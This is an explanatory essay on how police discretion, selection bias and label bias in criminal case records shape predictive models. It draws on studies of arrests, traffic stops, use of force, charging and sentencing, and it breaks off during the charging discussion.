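# How Police Discretion and Racial Disparities Enter Predictive Models Built on Criminal Case Records

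## What a case record contains and what a model learns from it

Predictive models in criminal justice are statistical tools that use data on past cases to estimate how likely an event is, such as a released defendant being arrested again, a burglary on a certain block, or detectives solving an open case. Police, courts and parole boards consult these estimates when they decide whom to hold, where to patrol and what to investigate. The data come from case records, each of which covers one incident, suspect or prosecution and includes details such as the offense, the evidence, any arrest, the charge and the outcome. Officials write these records as they work, and much of what they record is their own decisions. An arrest record for disorderly conduct is evidence that someone was disorderly, or that an officer thought so, and also that the officer chose an arrest over a warning.

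Discretion is the usual word for this freedom to choose among lawful actions. *The Justice System*, an overview from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics, explains that every legal system has it because legislators cannot foresee every situation, so they leave officials to judge whether to act at all, how the law classifies what happened, and which response fits. If officials make those judgments differently for different racial groups, the groups' records will differ even where their conduct is the same.

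### The path of a case

The table follows a case through the American system, where most of the research comes from. Practice varies by state and county, and many cases skip a step.

| Step | Who decides | What the record gains |
|---|---|---|
| Offense comes to light | Victim, witness or patrol officer | Date, hour, place, offense code, descriptions of victim and offender |
| Stop or search | Police officer | The stop, the stated reason, anything the officer found |
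| Arrest | Police officer | Arrest date and offense; the arrestee's age, sex and race |
| Charge | Prosecutor | Charges filed, reduced or dropped |
| Bail | Judge or magistrate | Release, its conditions, or detention |
| Plea or trial | Prosecutor and defendant, if they bargain; judge or jury | Guilty plea, conviction, acquittal or dismissal |
| Sentence | Judge, in some places a jury | Type and length of punishment |
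| Parole | Parole board | Release date, conditions, any return to prison |
| Later rearrest | Police officer | A new record, and a longer history for the same person |

Most offenses never enter a case record. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) draws on a national survey that asks people about crimes against them, whether or not they called the police. The police learned of about 48% of violent victimizations and 30% of property victimizations. Victims reported three in four car thefts but only one in four other thefts. Their reasons for not reporting crimes included fear of reprisal, reluctance to get the offender into trouble, and a belief that the police would do nothing. The estimates for individual types of violent crime are rough because only half the usual sample answered the older questionnaire that year, and the figure for robbery jumped from 42% to 73% in twelve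 months.

Criminal Justice Datasheets, a guide to research data on the justice system, separates reported crime, which a victim or third party brings to the police, from discovered crime, which officers find through stops, searches or sting operations. A car theft usually enters the files because the owner reports it. Drug possession has no such complainant, so records of it mostly reflect where officers looked.

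The officer's report then follows a national template, the FBI's National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), which has 58 data fields. According to the FBI's 2025 manual, police enter the offense as they understand it after a preliminary investigation and do not report what a prosecutor or jury later finds. For minor offenses such as disorderly conduct, loitering and drunk driving, they report only arrests. If an officer breaks up a rowdy crowd and sends everyone home, the incident does not appear in the national file.

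A case record also shows whether police cleared the case, meaning that they closed it as solved, usually by arrest. Under the FBI's rules, the first arrest clears every offense in the incident. Police can also clear a case "by exceptional means", without an arrest. The IJIS Institute's *Exceptional Clearance Data Element in NIBRS* (2025) lists the permitted grounds: the offender has died, the prosecutor has declined the case, another jurisdiction has custody, the victim refuses to cooperate, or the offender is a juvenile whom police did not take into custody. Officers must at least have identified an offender, have enough evidence to arrest and charge, and know exactly where that person is. So "cleared" may mean that police arrested a robber, or that they found one but the victim refused to cooperate. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), police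 cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes in 2025, by either route.

### Events, decisions and mixtures

For anyone building a model, the useful question about a field is how much of it an official could have made come out otherwise.

Some fields in a case record depend mainly on the event itself, such as whether the offender had a gun, how serious the victim's injury was, and what time the offense happened. Victims misremember and officers mistype, but nobody chooses these values. Other fields, such as the charge code, arrest, clearance, bail order and sentence, record only an official's choice among several lawful options.

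Witness statements, video and victim cooperation depend both on the circumstances of the offense and on what police do. Video reaches the file only if a camera covered the scene and someone collects the footage before the shop records over it. A witness must have seen something, be willing to talk, and meet an officer who asks. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, point out that willingness to help varies with trust in the police, which misconduct and frequent street stops reduce. They also note that NIBRS has almost no information on cooperation apart from the exceptional-clearance code for a victim's refusal. A model built on those data cannot take cooperation into account, however much it affects the outcome.

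These kinds of field overlap. The offense code, for example, looks like a plain fact about the event, but it can depend on an officer's judgment. The manual on the State of Missouri site classifies pulling a bag from someone's hand as purse-snatching, a form of theft. If the thief used more force than the snatch required, or the victim resisted in any way, it counts as robbery, a violent crime. An officer decides which offense to record, often from the victim's account alone. Someone has to record race, too. Fogliato and colleagues found that the ethnicity field in NIBRS was often empty and that nearly every Hispanic victim was recorded as White, which makes any comparison of White and Black cases in those data less clear.

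### What makes up a recorded arrest

An arrest appears in the records only after three things have happened, and the probabilities multiply:

P(recorded arrest) = P(offense) × P(police learn of it, given an offense) × P(arrest, given that they know)

This applies to one person, one type of offense and one year. It leaves out wrongful arrests and false reports, both of which occur. For discovered crime, the last two factors are almost a single factor, because the officer who finds the drugs usually makes the arrest.

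Tapp and Coen estimate that 30.5% of property crimes nationally are reported, and the FBI clearance rate was 17.4%, so roughly 5 in 100 property crimes end in a clearance. For violent crime other than simple assault (an attack with no weapon and no serious injury), the corresponding rates are 60.2% and 47.4%, which gives about 29 in 100. These estimates are loose because the two sources cover different years and define crimes differently, and some clearances involve no arrest. Still, for most crimes, arrest records capture only a small share of what happened, and which crimes they include depends on the decisions of victims and officials.

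Now suppose two groups of 1,000 people each. The numbers are invented.

| | Commit the offense | Police learn of it | Arrest, once they know | Recorded arrests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 40% | 30% | 12 |
| Group B, if it offends more | 20% | 40% | 30% | 24 |
| Group B, if police learn of more | 10% | 80% | 30% | 24 |
| Group B, if police arrest more readily | 10% | 40% | 60% | 24 |

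In Group A, 100 people offend, and police learn of 40 of them and arrest 12. Group B has 24 recorded arrests in every version, so the arrest counts in the last column can't show which version is true. Equal arrest counts are no more informative, because Group B would also have 12 arrests if it offended twice as often and police learned of its offenses half as often.

The legal scholar Mayson builds her analysis in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) on two possible explanations for a racial gap in arrests: a difference in offending, or enforcement and reporting that distort the picture of offending. She complains that people on each side of the debate tend to assume their preferred explanation without stating it. The remedy depends on the explanation, because better data can sometimes correct a distortion but cannot remove a gap that comes from a real difference in how often people commit the crime.

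### Disparity and discrimination

A disparity is a difference in outcomes between racial groups, whatever its cause. Discrimination is different treatment of people who are alike in the respects that should matter to the decision. All three versions of Group B show a disparity. Discrimination might explain the last two, but it might not, since police may learn of more offenses in a neighborhood because its residents call more often.

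Fogliato and colleagues examined about 500,000 simple assaults in Tennessee from 2007 to 2016. In Memphis, 26% of the assaults led to an arrest, and the records list 89% of the offenders as Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were listed as Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. When the two areas are combined, however, the arrest rate is 15 percentage points higher for White offenders, because so many of the Black offenders were in Memphis, where police made fewer arrests. This disparity is real, and the opposite of what most readers would expect, but it is not evidence that officers in either area treated similar suspects differently by race. It is fair to ask, separately, whether Memphis police should have solved more assaults, given that most victims of Black offenders there are probably Black too.

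### Features, labels and fitted patterns

To build a model, an analyst arranges past cases in a table with one row per case. The columns that the model uses as input are its features. The column it learns to predict is the label. Fogliato and colleagues did this for about 3.5 million violent incidents from 16 states. Their features included the injury, the presence of a firearm, whether it was day or night, whether the victim knew the offender, and the age, sex and race of both; their label was whether police made an arrest. They used logistic regression, a standard method with the form

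P(arrest) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a feature and each b is a weight. A computer finds the weights that make the outcomes in the table most probable, then applies them to new cases. More elaborate methods allow more complicated patterns, but they are also fitted to recorded outcomes.

This procedure does not identify why a pattern holds. Suppose police made an arrest in 60 of 100 past cases with a gun and in 30 of 100 without one. The model will give the next gun case a 60% chance of arrest. The weight on guns will be the same whether the pattern arises because witnesses remember guns or because the department sends its best detectives to gun cases. If the department reassigns its detectives, the prediction may become wrong even though nothing about guns has changed. Fogliato and colleagues found a similar problem with race. The weight on the offender's race changed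 in size, and sometimes in sign, depending on which crimes were in the sample, and they concluded that no one could infer a causal effect of race from such a model.

Case records often lack the outcome that matters. A judge deciding on bail wants to know whether the defendant will commit a crime. No file lists everyone who committed one, so developers train on rearrest. Rearrest is a proxy label, which is a recorded outcome used in place of an unrecorded one. Mayson observes that most tools sold as predictors of future crime actually predict future arrest. In every version of the invented example, a model trained on arrests would score Group B at twice the risk of Group A, although in two versions Group B's members offend no more often than Group A's. An error like this, which differs systematically between groups or places, is called label bias.

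The same field can supply both a feature and the label. For example, a model can use a person's prior arrests, including one from 2019, as a feature and whether the person is arrested after release as the label.

### The tools and the central argument

Agencies use these models for three purposes. Some tools score people. *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (Huq, 2019) describes two of them. COMPAS converts answers to some 137 questions into a risk score from 1 to 10 for bail and parole decisions, and Chicago's Strategic Subjects List ranked people known to the police by their risk of involvement in a shooting. Other tools forecast where crime is likely, to help commanders choose which areas to patrol. Case triage tools estimate which open investigations police are likely to solve, so that supervisors can allocate detectives' time.

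The central argument about all these models is that they reproduce past choices if their features or label reflect those choices and their output influences new ones. A rearrest model that counts prior arrests meets the first condition through both its features and its label, because both record arrests. It meets the second when a judge detains someone because of the score. In patrol forecasting, the new choices also generate the next round of records, which creates a feedback loop. If nobody acts on a model's output, the model changes nothing for a defendant, even if it reflects every past decision in the file.

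Mayson argues more broadly that prediction is like a mirror of the past, reflecting unequal offending as well as unequal policing. In her view, a judge's intuition also reflects the past, though less clearly, so discarding the algorithm would not remove the inequality. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much of a given record reflects a person's conduct and how much reflects officials' choices. The mix varies by offense, because police have little discretion to drop a case once they identify a murderer but can choose to ignore someone loitering.

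## Police choices about whom to stop and arrest, and what the records leave out

Researchers can tell how much of a record reflects a person's conduct and how much reflects an officer's choice only if they have a measure of conduct that did not come from the police. They have no such measure for most offenses, but they do for speeding, because a phone in a moving car logs its position whether or not an officer is watching.

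### Speeding measured by phone

In *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) studied 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida, using data from 2017 to 2020. Lyft's app transmitted each driver's location every ten seconds, as Beckwith explains in *Rideshare data reveal discriminatory policing for speeding in Florida*. The team calculated speeds from the distance between consecutive readings, then obtained Florida's records of speeding citations and tried to identify the reading that matched the speeding behind each one. Because the time on a ticket is only approximate, they estimated the time of the stop from when the car slowed down. Among the readings just before the stop, they favored those on a road with the same speed limit as the one on the ticket, then the fastest, then the nearest in time.

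Across about 19.4 million readings, police were 24 to 33% more likely to cite a minority driver than a White driver going the same speed. Minority drivers also paid 23 to 34% more in fines. The ranges come from different statistical methods.

It matters that the speeds came from phones rather than from tickets, because officers in Florida regularly write a lower speed on the ticket than the one they measured, according to Econofact, a site on which economists explain their research. A ticket for ten miles per hour over the limit costs roughly $75 more than one for nine, so writing the lower speed is a favor to the driver. Minority drivers more often encounter officers who never do this. A researcher who relied on ticketed speeds would mistake some of this leniency for slower driving.

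Officers might cite minority drivers more often because they expect those drivers to crash or speed again. Economists call judging a person by the average of a group "statistical discrimination." But accident and reoffense rates were similar for minority and White drivers, and Aggarwal and colleagues infer that animus causes the gap in citations. The evidence for animus is weaker than the evidence for the gap. An officer who wrongly believes that minority drivers are more dangerous would produce the same pattern without any hostility. The study also includes only about 1,400 citations, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025), so it might miss a small difference in reoffending.

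The 1,400 citations amount to about one for every 160 of the 222,838 drivers, so the gap adds little to any one driver's risk. Lyft drivers also have a stronger reason than most people to avoid tickets. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research center at the University of Chicago, notes in its summary of an earlier version of the paper that the findings may not extend to other drivers or states.

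For the 45.7% of drivers who were registered voters, the team used the race they had reported in Florida's voter file. For the rest, the team used a model that predicts race from profile photos, names and home areas. The model's errors would probably hide a real gap more than create a false one. The records cover citations, so a driver let off with a warning looks the same as one who was never stopped.

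### Where officers spend their time

Aggarwal and colleagues compared drivers at the same place and time, so their estimate leaves out any effect of where commanders send patrols. In *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities*, Chen and colleagues (2021) used phone data to track police officers instead. Officers spent considerably more time in Black neighborhoods, even after the researchers adjusted for population density, social and economic conditions, and crime-driven demand for policing. Roughly half of the racial disparity in arrests was associated with this extra presence. How much of the disparity the presence caused is unclear, since heavily patrolled places may differ in ways that nobody measured. The disparity in presence was smaller in cities with more diverse supervisors, but not in those with more diverse officers.

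Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*, compared the driving speeds of about 270,000 people in ten cities with nearly 800,000 speeding stops. The share of driving time that people spent at least nine miles per hour over the limit had almost no relationship to a neighborhood's racial makeup. Enforcement was related to racial makeup, but the direction varied by city. In Mesa, Arizona, their estimates imply that a police beat where 75% of residents are non-White has almost three times as many speeding stops as one where 75% are White, given the same driving and speeding. In Houston, it has a little over half as many. Across the ten cities, the mostly non-White beat has about 20% more stops on average, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true difference could be close to zero.

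Speeding stops are also concentrated in small parts of each city, where areas with 10% of the residents account for 56 to 76% of the stops. A speed trap on one wide road through a Black neighborhood would produce a large racial disparity even if the officer there ticketed everyone alike. Whether that is discrimination depends on why the department chose the road.

For traffic stops of every kind, all ten cities had more stops per hour of driving in less White areas. This comparison is weaker than the one for speeding because nobody has counted other violations, such as broken taillights, in each neighborhood. The speeding results are limited too, because the driving data are from 2019 and early 2020, while the stops in Mesa, for example, are from 2014 to 2016.

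### The darkness test and the bar for a search

Most stops have no GPS data, so researchers look for patterns in the stop records. Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops across the United States*, estimated that a typical young man stopped for speeding had a 72% chance of getting a ticket instead of a warning if he was White, 75% if he was Black and 77% if he was Hispanic. The disparities were larger for searches. In the seven states with reliable data, the odds of a consent search, for which the officer needs only the driver's permission, were 2.2 times as high for Black drivers as for White drivers and 1.9 times as high for Hispanic drivers. These figures control for place, time, age and sex. The Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of that paper reports that police stopped Black drivers more often than White drivers, but Hispanic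 drivers slightly less often.

Two tests are meant to improve on such raw comparisons. The darkness test, which Grogger and Ridgeway used in 2006, checks whether officers stop different people when they can't see who is driving. If Black drivers make up 30% of stops on a road at 6:30 p.m. in June, when it is light, and 24% at the same time in December, when it is dark, officers are probably using race when they can see it. The clock time has to stay the same because different people drive at different times of day. Streetlights can let officers see a driver's race even after dark, which would hide some discrimination, and people may also drive differently in the dark.

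Researchers study searches by comparing how often officers find anything, but these averages can mislead. If searches of White drivers turn up drugs 30% of the time and searches of Black drivers 15%, officers seem to search Black drivers on weaker suspicion. Yet the same rates can arise when officers search everyone whose chance of carrying drugs is at least 10%, whatever their race. Suppose that half of the White drivers who meet that threshold have a 10% chance and half have a 50% chance, so 30% of searches succeed. If half of the Black drivers who meet it have a 10% chance and half have a 20% chance, 15% of searches succeed.

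The threshold test addresses this by using search rates and success rates together to estimate, for each group, how suspicion varies among drivers and how much suspicion officers require before searching. The estimates depend on an assumption about the shape of that variation. According to the Fines and Fees Justice Center, Pierson and colleagues concluded that officers generally require less suspicion to search Black and Hispanic drivers than White drivers.

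### Violent offenses

Police have less choice when a victim reports a robbery than when they decide whom to pull over, search or arrest for drugs. For this reason, the criminologists Beck and Blumstein concluded that arrests for violent crime could serve as an almost racially unbiased measure of who commits it. Fogliato and colleagues describe the evidence for this view. The racial mix of attackers that victims describe in surveys roughly matches that of people arrested. Several earlier studies also found that police arrest Black violent offenders at lower rates than White ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that excess enforcement explains the number of Black arrestees.

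Their own data, on violent incidents known to police in 16 states from 2007 to 2016, mostly agree on that last point.

| Offense | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Average gap within states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 6 points |

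The gaps shrink within states because, as in Tennessee, Black offenders are more often in places where police make few arrests of anyone. In Michigan, for example, Detroit accounts for 36% of simple assaults with a Black offender but only 2% of those with a White offender. Detroit police made an arrest in 20% of simple assaults, compared with 43% in the rest of the state, and arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. South Carolina fits this pattern less well, because the gap was large both in its core cities and in the surrounding areas.

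Nothing here contradicts Beck and Blumstein's view on the direction of bias, since there is no sign that harder enforcement against Black people produces their share of violent arrests. If anything, arrests understate Black offending relative to White offending for robbery and assault. But the chance of arrest varies widely by place, which makes arrests a less accurate measure than their view implies. The same simple assault was less than half as likely to end in arrest in Detroit as elsewhere in Michigan, and the arrest rate ranged from under 35% in Arkansas to 82% in Vermont. Arrest counts that are roughly fair between races overall can therefore still be badly wrong when used to compare two people, which is a problem for models trained to predict rearrest.

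A lower arrest rate for Black offenders does not necessarily benefit Black people, since the victims are mostly Black too. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the lower rate may reflect weaker cooperation with police, but also that departments may put less effort into cases in which Black people are assaulted or robbed. Consistent with the second explanation, the link between a White offender and a higher chance of arrest was weaker, and sometimes reversed, when the victim was Black. Research on which homicides police solve offers similar explanations.

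These data have gaps that could affect the findings. The team kept only incidents with one victim and one offender, and some agencies may not report incidents that lead to no arrest, which would inflate their arrest rates. The team also cites Lantz and Wenger, who studied incidents in which Black and White people offended together. They found that arrests were less likely overall when the offender was Black, but that among people who took part in the same crime, Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. The second comparison holds the place, the victim and police effort constant, so it is probably the better guide to how officers treat similar suspects, though incidents with both Black and White offenders are unusual.

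### How stop records can reverse a disparity

Fogliato and colleagues could count the violent incidents that led to no arrest, but stop records leave out people whom officers watched and chose not to stop. This gap can create selection bias, the distortion that arises when records cover only the people or events that officials chose to record. In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) show that selection bias can hide discrimination even from a researcher with excellent data on every stop.

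In an invented example, police observe 1,000 Black and 1,000 White people, and 100 in each group behave in a seriously suspicious way. Officers stop those 200 people, plus 300 other Black people and 100 other White people.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| People observed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Serious stops | 100 | 100 |
| Other stops | 300 | 100 |
| Force in serious stops | 24 (24%) | 20 (20%) |
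| Force in other stops | 7.2 (2.4%) | 2 (2%) |
| Force per recorded stop | 31.2 of 400 = 7.8% | 22 of 200 = 11% |
| Force per person observed | 3.1% | 2.2% |

Police stopped more Black people than White people for minor reasons, and in each kind of stop they used force on Black people a fifth more often. Yet the records show force in 7.8% of stops of Black people and 11% of stops of White people, because the extra minor stops, which rarely involve force, lower the overall rate for Black people. A researcher who has only the records would conclude that officers treat Black people less harshly.

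To correct the comparison, one needs the share of recorded Black stops that officers would not have made if the person had been White. Knox and colleagues call this share ρ (rho). In the example it is 200 of 400, or 0.5. Had those 200 people been White, there would have been no stop and so no force, whereas the simple comparison assumes force in 11% of them. Adding that back gives the effect of race on the Black people whom police stopped:

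extra force per Black stop = (Black rate − White rate) + ρ × White rate

= (7.8 − 11) + 0.5 × 11 = 2.3 per 100 stops

Over 400 stops, that makes 9.2 extra uses of force, the difference between the 31.2 that happened and the 22 that would have happened to White people. The result depends heavily on ρ, and the stop records contain almost no information about its value. If ρ is below about 0.29, the formula gives a negative number and police appear to favor Black people.

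The correction rests on four assumptions:

- Officers report every use of force.
- They never stop a White person in circumstances where they would let a Black person pass.
- Force is at least as common in stops that officers would make regardless of race as in stops that depend on race.
- Once the analyst allows for recorded facts such as place and time, officers meet Black and White people in comparable circumstances.

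The last assumption is the hardest to accept, and Knox and colleagues don't claim to have solved that problem. They argue that earlier studies needed the same assumption, and also had to assume either that no stops depended on race or that force was equally common in stops that depended on race and stops that didn't.

Even when ρ is known, some questions can be answered only with a range. Finding the effect of race across all 600 stops also requires estimating how often officers would have used force against the 200 White people if they had been Black. The best guide is the 200 Black stops that officers would have made anyway, but the records don't show which stops those were. The rate of force in those 200 was 7.8% if force was spread evenly over all Black stops, and 15.6% if all of it occurred in those 200. The overall effect therefore lies between 0.5 and 3.1 extra uses of force per 100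 stops, limits that Knox and colleagues call bounds. The true figure, calculated from the full table, is 2.3.

In 2019, the economist Fryer analyzed about 5 million pedestrian stops made in New York from 2003 to 2013. Police used force on Black and Hispanic people 779,894 times in those stops, where "force" includes laying hands on someone. The conventional method implies that 10% of these uses of force would not have happened if the person had been White. The corrected method, applied to the same stops, raises that figure to 39%. The estimated number of people handcuffed who would not have been if they were White rises from about 10,000 to about 56,000.

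The estimates of ρ, the share of stops of Black people that depended on race, come from two earlier studies. Gelman, Fagan and Kiss compared stops with previous arrests for each racial group, and their results imply about 32%. Goel, Rao and Shroff compared how often stops turned up evidence of the suspected crime, and their results imply at least 34%. The similarity is reassuring, though both methods rely on police records. The 32% figure is too low if earlier arrests reflect discrimination, and could be too high if officers noticed real signs of crime that no form captures.

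The team has corrected the article twice. An *Erratum* (2020) changed one comparison, on pushing Hispanic suspects against a wall, from eleven times the conventional estimate to nine times. In a *Corrigendum* (2026), Knox, Lowe and Mummolo disclosed that a coding error in one table had set ρ for Black people to 0.35 instead of the stated 0.32. Using 0.32 changes the numbers slightly but does not change the conclusions.

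### When the records are enough

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues replied in 2020 that "concerns about post-treatment bias may be misplaced". Post-treatment bias is the technical name for this kind of selection problem. They argued that records can be enough to study a later decision if a condition they call subset ignorability holds. Roughly, Black and White people whom police stopped and whose records look alike must also be alike in everything else that affects the later decision.

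If each stop form in the invented example states whether the behavior was seriously suspicious, a researcher can compare 24% with 20%, and 2.4% with 2%. Both comparisons correctly show that officers use force on Black people a fifth more often. Without that entry, the condition fails and the comparison wrongly shows that officers use force on Black people less often.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, answered that the condition is far less plausible than it sounds. If officers stop Black people for jaywalking or assault but White people only for assault, the condition requires officers to be just as violent toward jaywalkers as toward people committing assault. More generally, they prove that when the controls are imperfect, the condition holds only if the error from missing information exactly cancels the error from selective stops, which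 they see no reason to expect.

Whether the condition holds depends largely on what the later official knows. Gaebler and colleagues use the example of an arresting officer and a prosecutor. A prosecutor who works from a written file knows roughly what a researcher with the same file knows, so the condition seems reasonable there, unless the officer slanted the report. But an officer on the street reacts to tone of voice, posture and hunches, few of which are recorded, so Knox and colleagues have the stronger argument about police use of force.

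The two sides also differ on what they want to measure. Even with a perfect form, the comparison within categories covers only the decision to use force. It leaves out the 200 Black people officers would not have stopped if they had been White, and the roughly five uses of force that followed.

### An estimate from the busiest officers

Both sides had to reason about people who are missing from the records. Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025), in *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, found a way to estimate the racial mix of all potential arrestees, including those who were never arrested. Officers who work the same area at the same hours should encounter similar people, but some make far more arrests than others. The officers who make the most arrests come closest to arresting everyone whom any colleague would arrest, so the racial mix of their arrests provides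 the estimate.

In an analysis of about 2.2 million police shifts and 134,361 arrests from Chicago (2012 to 2015) and Seattle (2019 to 2022), Black people made up 56% of those arrested but about 49% of potential arrestees. Those shares imply that police are about 1.3 times as likely to arrest a Black potential arrestee as one who is not Black.

That ratio also corrects the racial gap in police use of force. Police used force in 2.3% of arrests of non-Black people and 2.85% of arrests of Black people, a gap of 0.55 percentage points. But a smaller proportion of non-Black potential arrestees were arrested. Dividing 2.3% by 1.32 adjusts for this difference and lowers the non-Black rate to about 1.7%, which doubles the gap to 1.1 points. About 70% of the corrected gap remains among people of the same age, sex and type of offense.

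This method is an advance because it needs no outside estimate of ρ, but it assumes that the busiest officers would arrest anyone their colleagues would. The team's statistical checks did not contradict this assumption. If the busiest officers discriminate too, their arrests overstate the Black share of people who deserved arrest, and the true disparity is larger than the estimate. The results also leave out force used without an arrest, which was 38% of incidents in Chicago and 20% in Seattle.

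The correction doesn't always find discrimination. Fryer had found that police were, if anything, less likely to shoot Black people. When Goncalves and colleagues applied their Chicago and Seattle estimates to his figures, that gap shrank but did not reverse.

Goncalves and colleagues found that police are more likely to arrest Black people, while the table of violent offenses shows higher arrest rates for White offenders. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies count different things. Fogliato and colleagues started with violent crimes that police already knew about and measured how many led to an arrest. Goncalves and colleagues studied patrol officers and left out detectives, who handle many of those cases. The additional arrests made by the busiest patrol officers were mostly for less serious crimes. Police could under-enforce laws against violence in Black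 neighborhoods while over-enforcing laws against minor offenses there.

National figures also suggest that arrest is an important point at which racial disparities arise. Goncalves and colleagues point out that Black people make up about 12% of the US population and, according to a national survey, about 12% of people in police-initiated contacts, but 26% of arrestees. The survey result seems to conflict with the research on traffic stops, although an overall figure could hide a gap in particular places or for particular kinds of stop.

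### Auditing a model on police data

Suppose a department trains a model on the 600 stops in the invented example to warn officers which stops are likely to turn violent. If its features include race or something closely related to it, the model will learn a risk of 7.8% for Black people and 11% for White people. When an auditor checks the predictions against stops held out of training, they match the records for both groups. The auditor may even report that the predictions favor Black people, and the records will contain no evidence to the contrary. Adding more stop records won't fix this, because officers make the same choice about whom to stop before any record is created.

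A count of the people whom police observed would help. Knox and colleagues show that, under the four assumptions above, the numbers of Black and White people observed in comparable circumstances are enough to recover the effect of race across all encounters. In the example, an auditor could use these numbers to calculate the 3.1% and 2.2% directly. Knox and colleagues suggest using highway cameras, which photograph every passing car. The phone data in Florida served much the same purpose for speeding. Without such a count, an auditor can still repeat the calculation for several values of ρ and report the value at which the conclusion changes. A finding that holds only if fewer than 29% of Black stops depended on race is much weaker than one that holds for any plausible figure.

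No single adjustment will correct every model, because the errors run in different directions. Citation records exaggerate how often minority drivers in Florida speed, while arrest records for robbery probably understate Black offending relative to White offending. Policing also distorts records of what people do after a stop or arrest. *High-Frequency Location Data Show That Race Affects the Likelihood of Being Stopped* (List, Brandon and colleagues, 2023), an earlier brief on the Lyft research, reports no racial difference in how often drivers sped again, although it notes that past studies commonly find higher recidivism among minorities. The researchers suspect that the usual figures reflect both reoffending and the amount of policing. An auditor who tested a model against those figures would count a prediction of equal reoffending as an error, even where it was correct.

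## Charging, bail and sentencing, and the outcomes these decisions leave unobserved

After an arrest, the case goes to prosecutors and judges, who did not see the offense and rely largely on what the police wrote down. Their own decisions then become part of the record, and a judge's decision to jail someone also determines which later events can appear in it.

### Charges and pleas

A prosecutor can decline a case, file the charge the police proposed, or file a lighter or heavier one, and can later offer to reduce the charge in exchange for a guilty plea. The record shows the charges filed and the charge of conviction, but not charges that the facts supported but the prosecutor left out. For example, if police find a gun in the car that took a man to a burglary, a federal prosecutor can charge the burglary alone or try to add a gun offense with a mandatory minimum sentence, which requires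 the judge to add at least five years. If the prosecutor leaves out the gun offense, the charges look like those of an unarmed burglar.

*Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences* (Rehavi and Starr, 2014) links the files of four federal agencies to follow 36,659 male US citizens from arrest to sentence. The men were arrested in fiscal years 2006 to 2008, mostly for weapons, property and violent offenses. The racial comparison adjusts for arrest offense, criminal history, age, education, court district and whether the investigation had several targets.

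| Outcome | White arrestees | Comparable Black arrestees |
|---|---|---|
| Any charge | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| Charge with a mandatory minimum | 7.5% | 12.4% |
| Any conviction | 90.6% | 89.6% |
| Any time in prison | 67.7% | About the same |
| Length of sentence | – | About 9% longer |

Before adjustment, Black arrestees received an average of 65 months and White arrestees 38, counting those who served no time as zero. Differences in arrest offense and criminal history explain most of that gap. Prosecutors' greater use of mandatory-minimum charges against Black men can explain more than half of the remaining 9% gap. In a broader sample that includes drug cases, the remaining gap is nearly 13%.

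Most earlier studies of racial disparity in sentencing compared people who faced the same recommended sentence under the federal guidelines. *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (Starr and Rehavi, 2013) objects that this recommendation depends on charging, plea bargaining and negotiation over the facts, so the results omit any disparity from those stages. Suppose two burglars each had a gun in the car, and the prosecutor added the gun charge only for the Black one. If the judge then gives each man the lowest sentence his charges allow, a study of the judge's decision will find no disparity, although the Black man will serve five years longer.

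Starting from the arrest offense avoids this problem but creates another, because the arrest offense is the police's account of what happened. Two men arrested for robbery may have done different things. And if officers arrest Black men on weaker evidence, prosecutors who weigh evidence the same way for everyone should file serious charges against them less often. In that case, even equal charging rates would suggest that prosecutors treated Black men more harshly.

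Studies of state and local prosecutors give a less consistent picture. Berdejó's *Criminalizing Race* (2018) found that in Wisconsin plea bargaining, White defendants were 25% more likely than Black defendants to have their most serious charge dropped or reduced. The gap was concentrated in misdemeanors and minor felonies, and among defendants with no prior convictions. Outcomes were about the same for Black and White defendants in serious felonies and among those with prior convictions. Berdejó suggests that when a defendant has no criminal record, prosecutors may use race to judge risk.

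MacDonald and Raphael (2020) studied San Francisco before and after a 2014 ballot measure that reduced some drug and property felonies to misdemeanors. Case characteristics explained nearly all of the racial differences in outcomes in both periods. The differences narrowed after the measure passed, as criminal history and pretrial detention had less influence on outcomes. Sloan (2024) used the near-random assignment of cases to prosecutors in Manhattan and found that, in property cases, prosecutors were more likely to win a conviction when the defendant was of a different race from their own. The study found no such effect for other crimes.

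Sargent and Weber (2021), in *Identifying biases in legal data*, report only a small racial gap in charge reductions in Cook County, Illinois. In narcotics and theft cases that ended in a guilty plea, 51% of White men and 48% of Black men had their charge reduced. The figures are unadjusted, and they exclude dismissed cases, so they would not show a racial gap in dismissals.

The evidence on charging is therefore mixed, as Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) also conclude in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, a paper on software that redacts race from police reports. The findings differ partly because the studies address different questions. Sloan's design best isolates the prosecutor's effect because prosecutors get cases by chance, but it only compares prosecutors with one another. If Black and White prosecutors were equally hard on Black defendants, the design would not detect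 it. MacDonald and Raphael treat a gap as explained when it is associated with criminal history or pretrial detention, but officials' earlier choices shape both, so an explained gap may still include discrimination. Rehavi and Starr also adjust for criminal history, but not for what happens at later stages.

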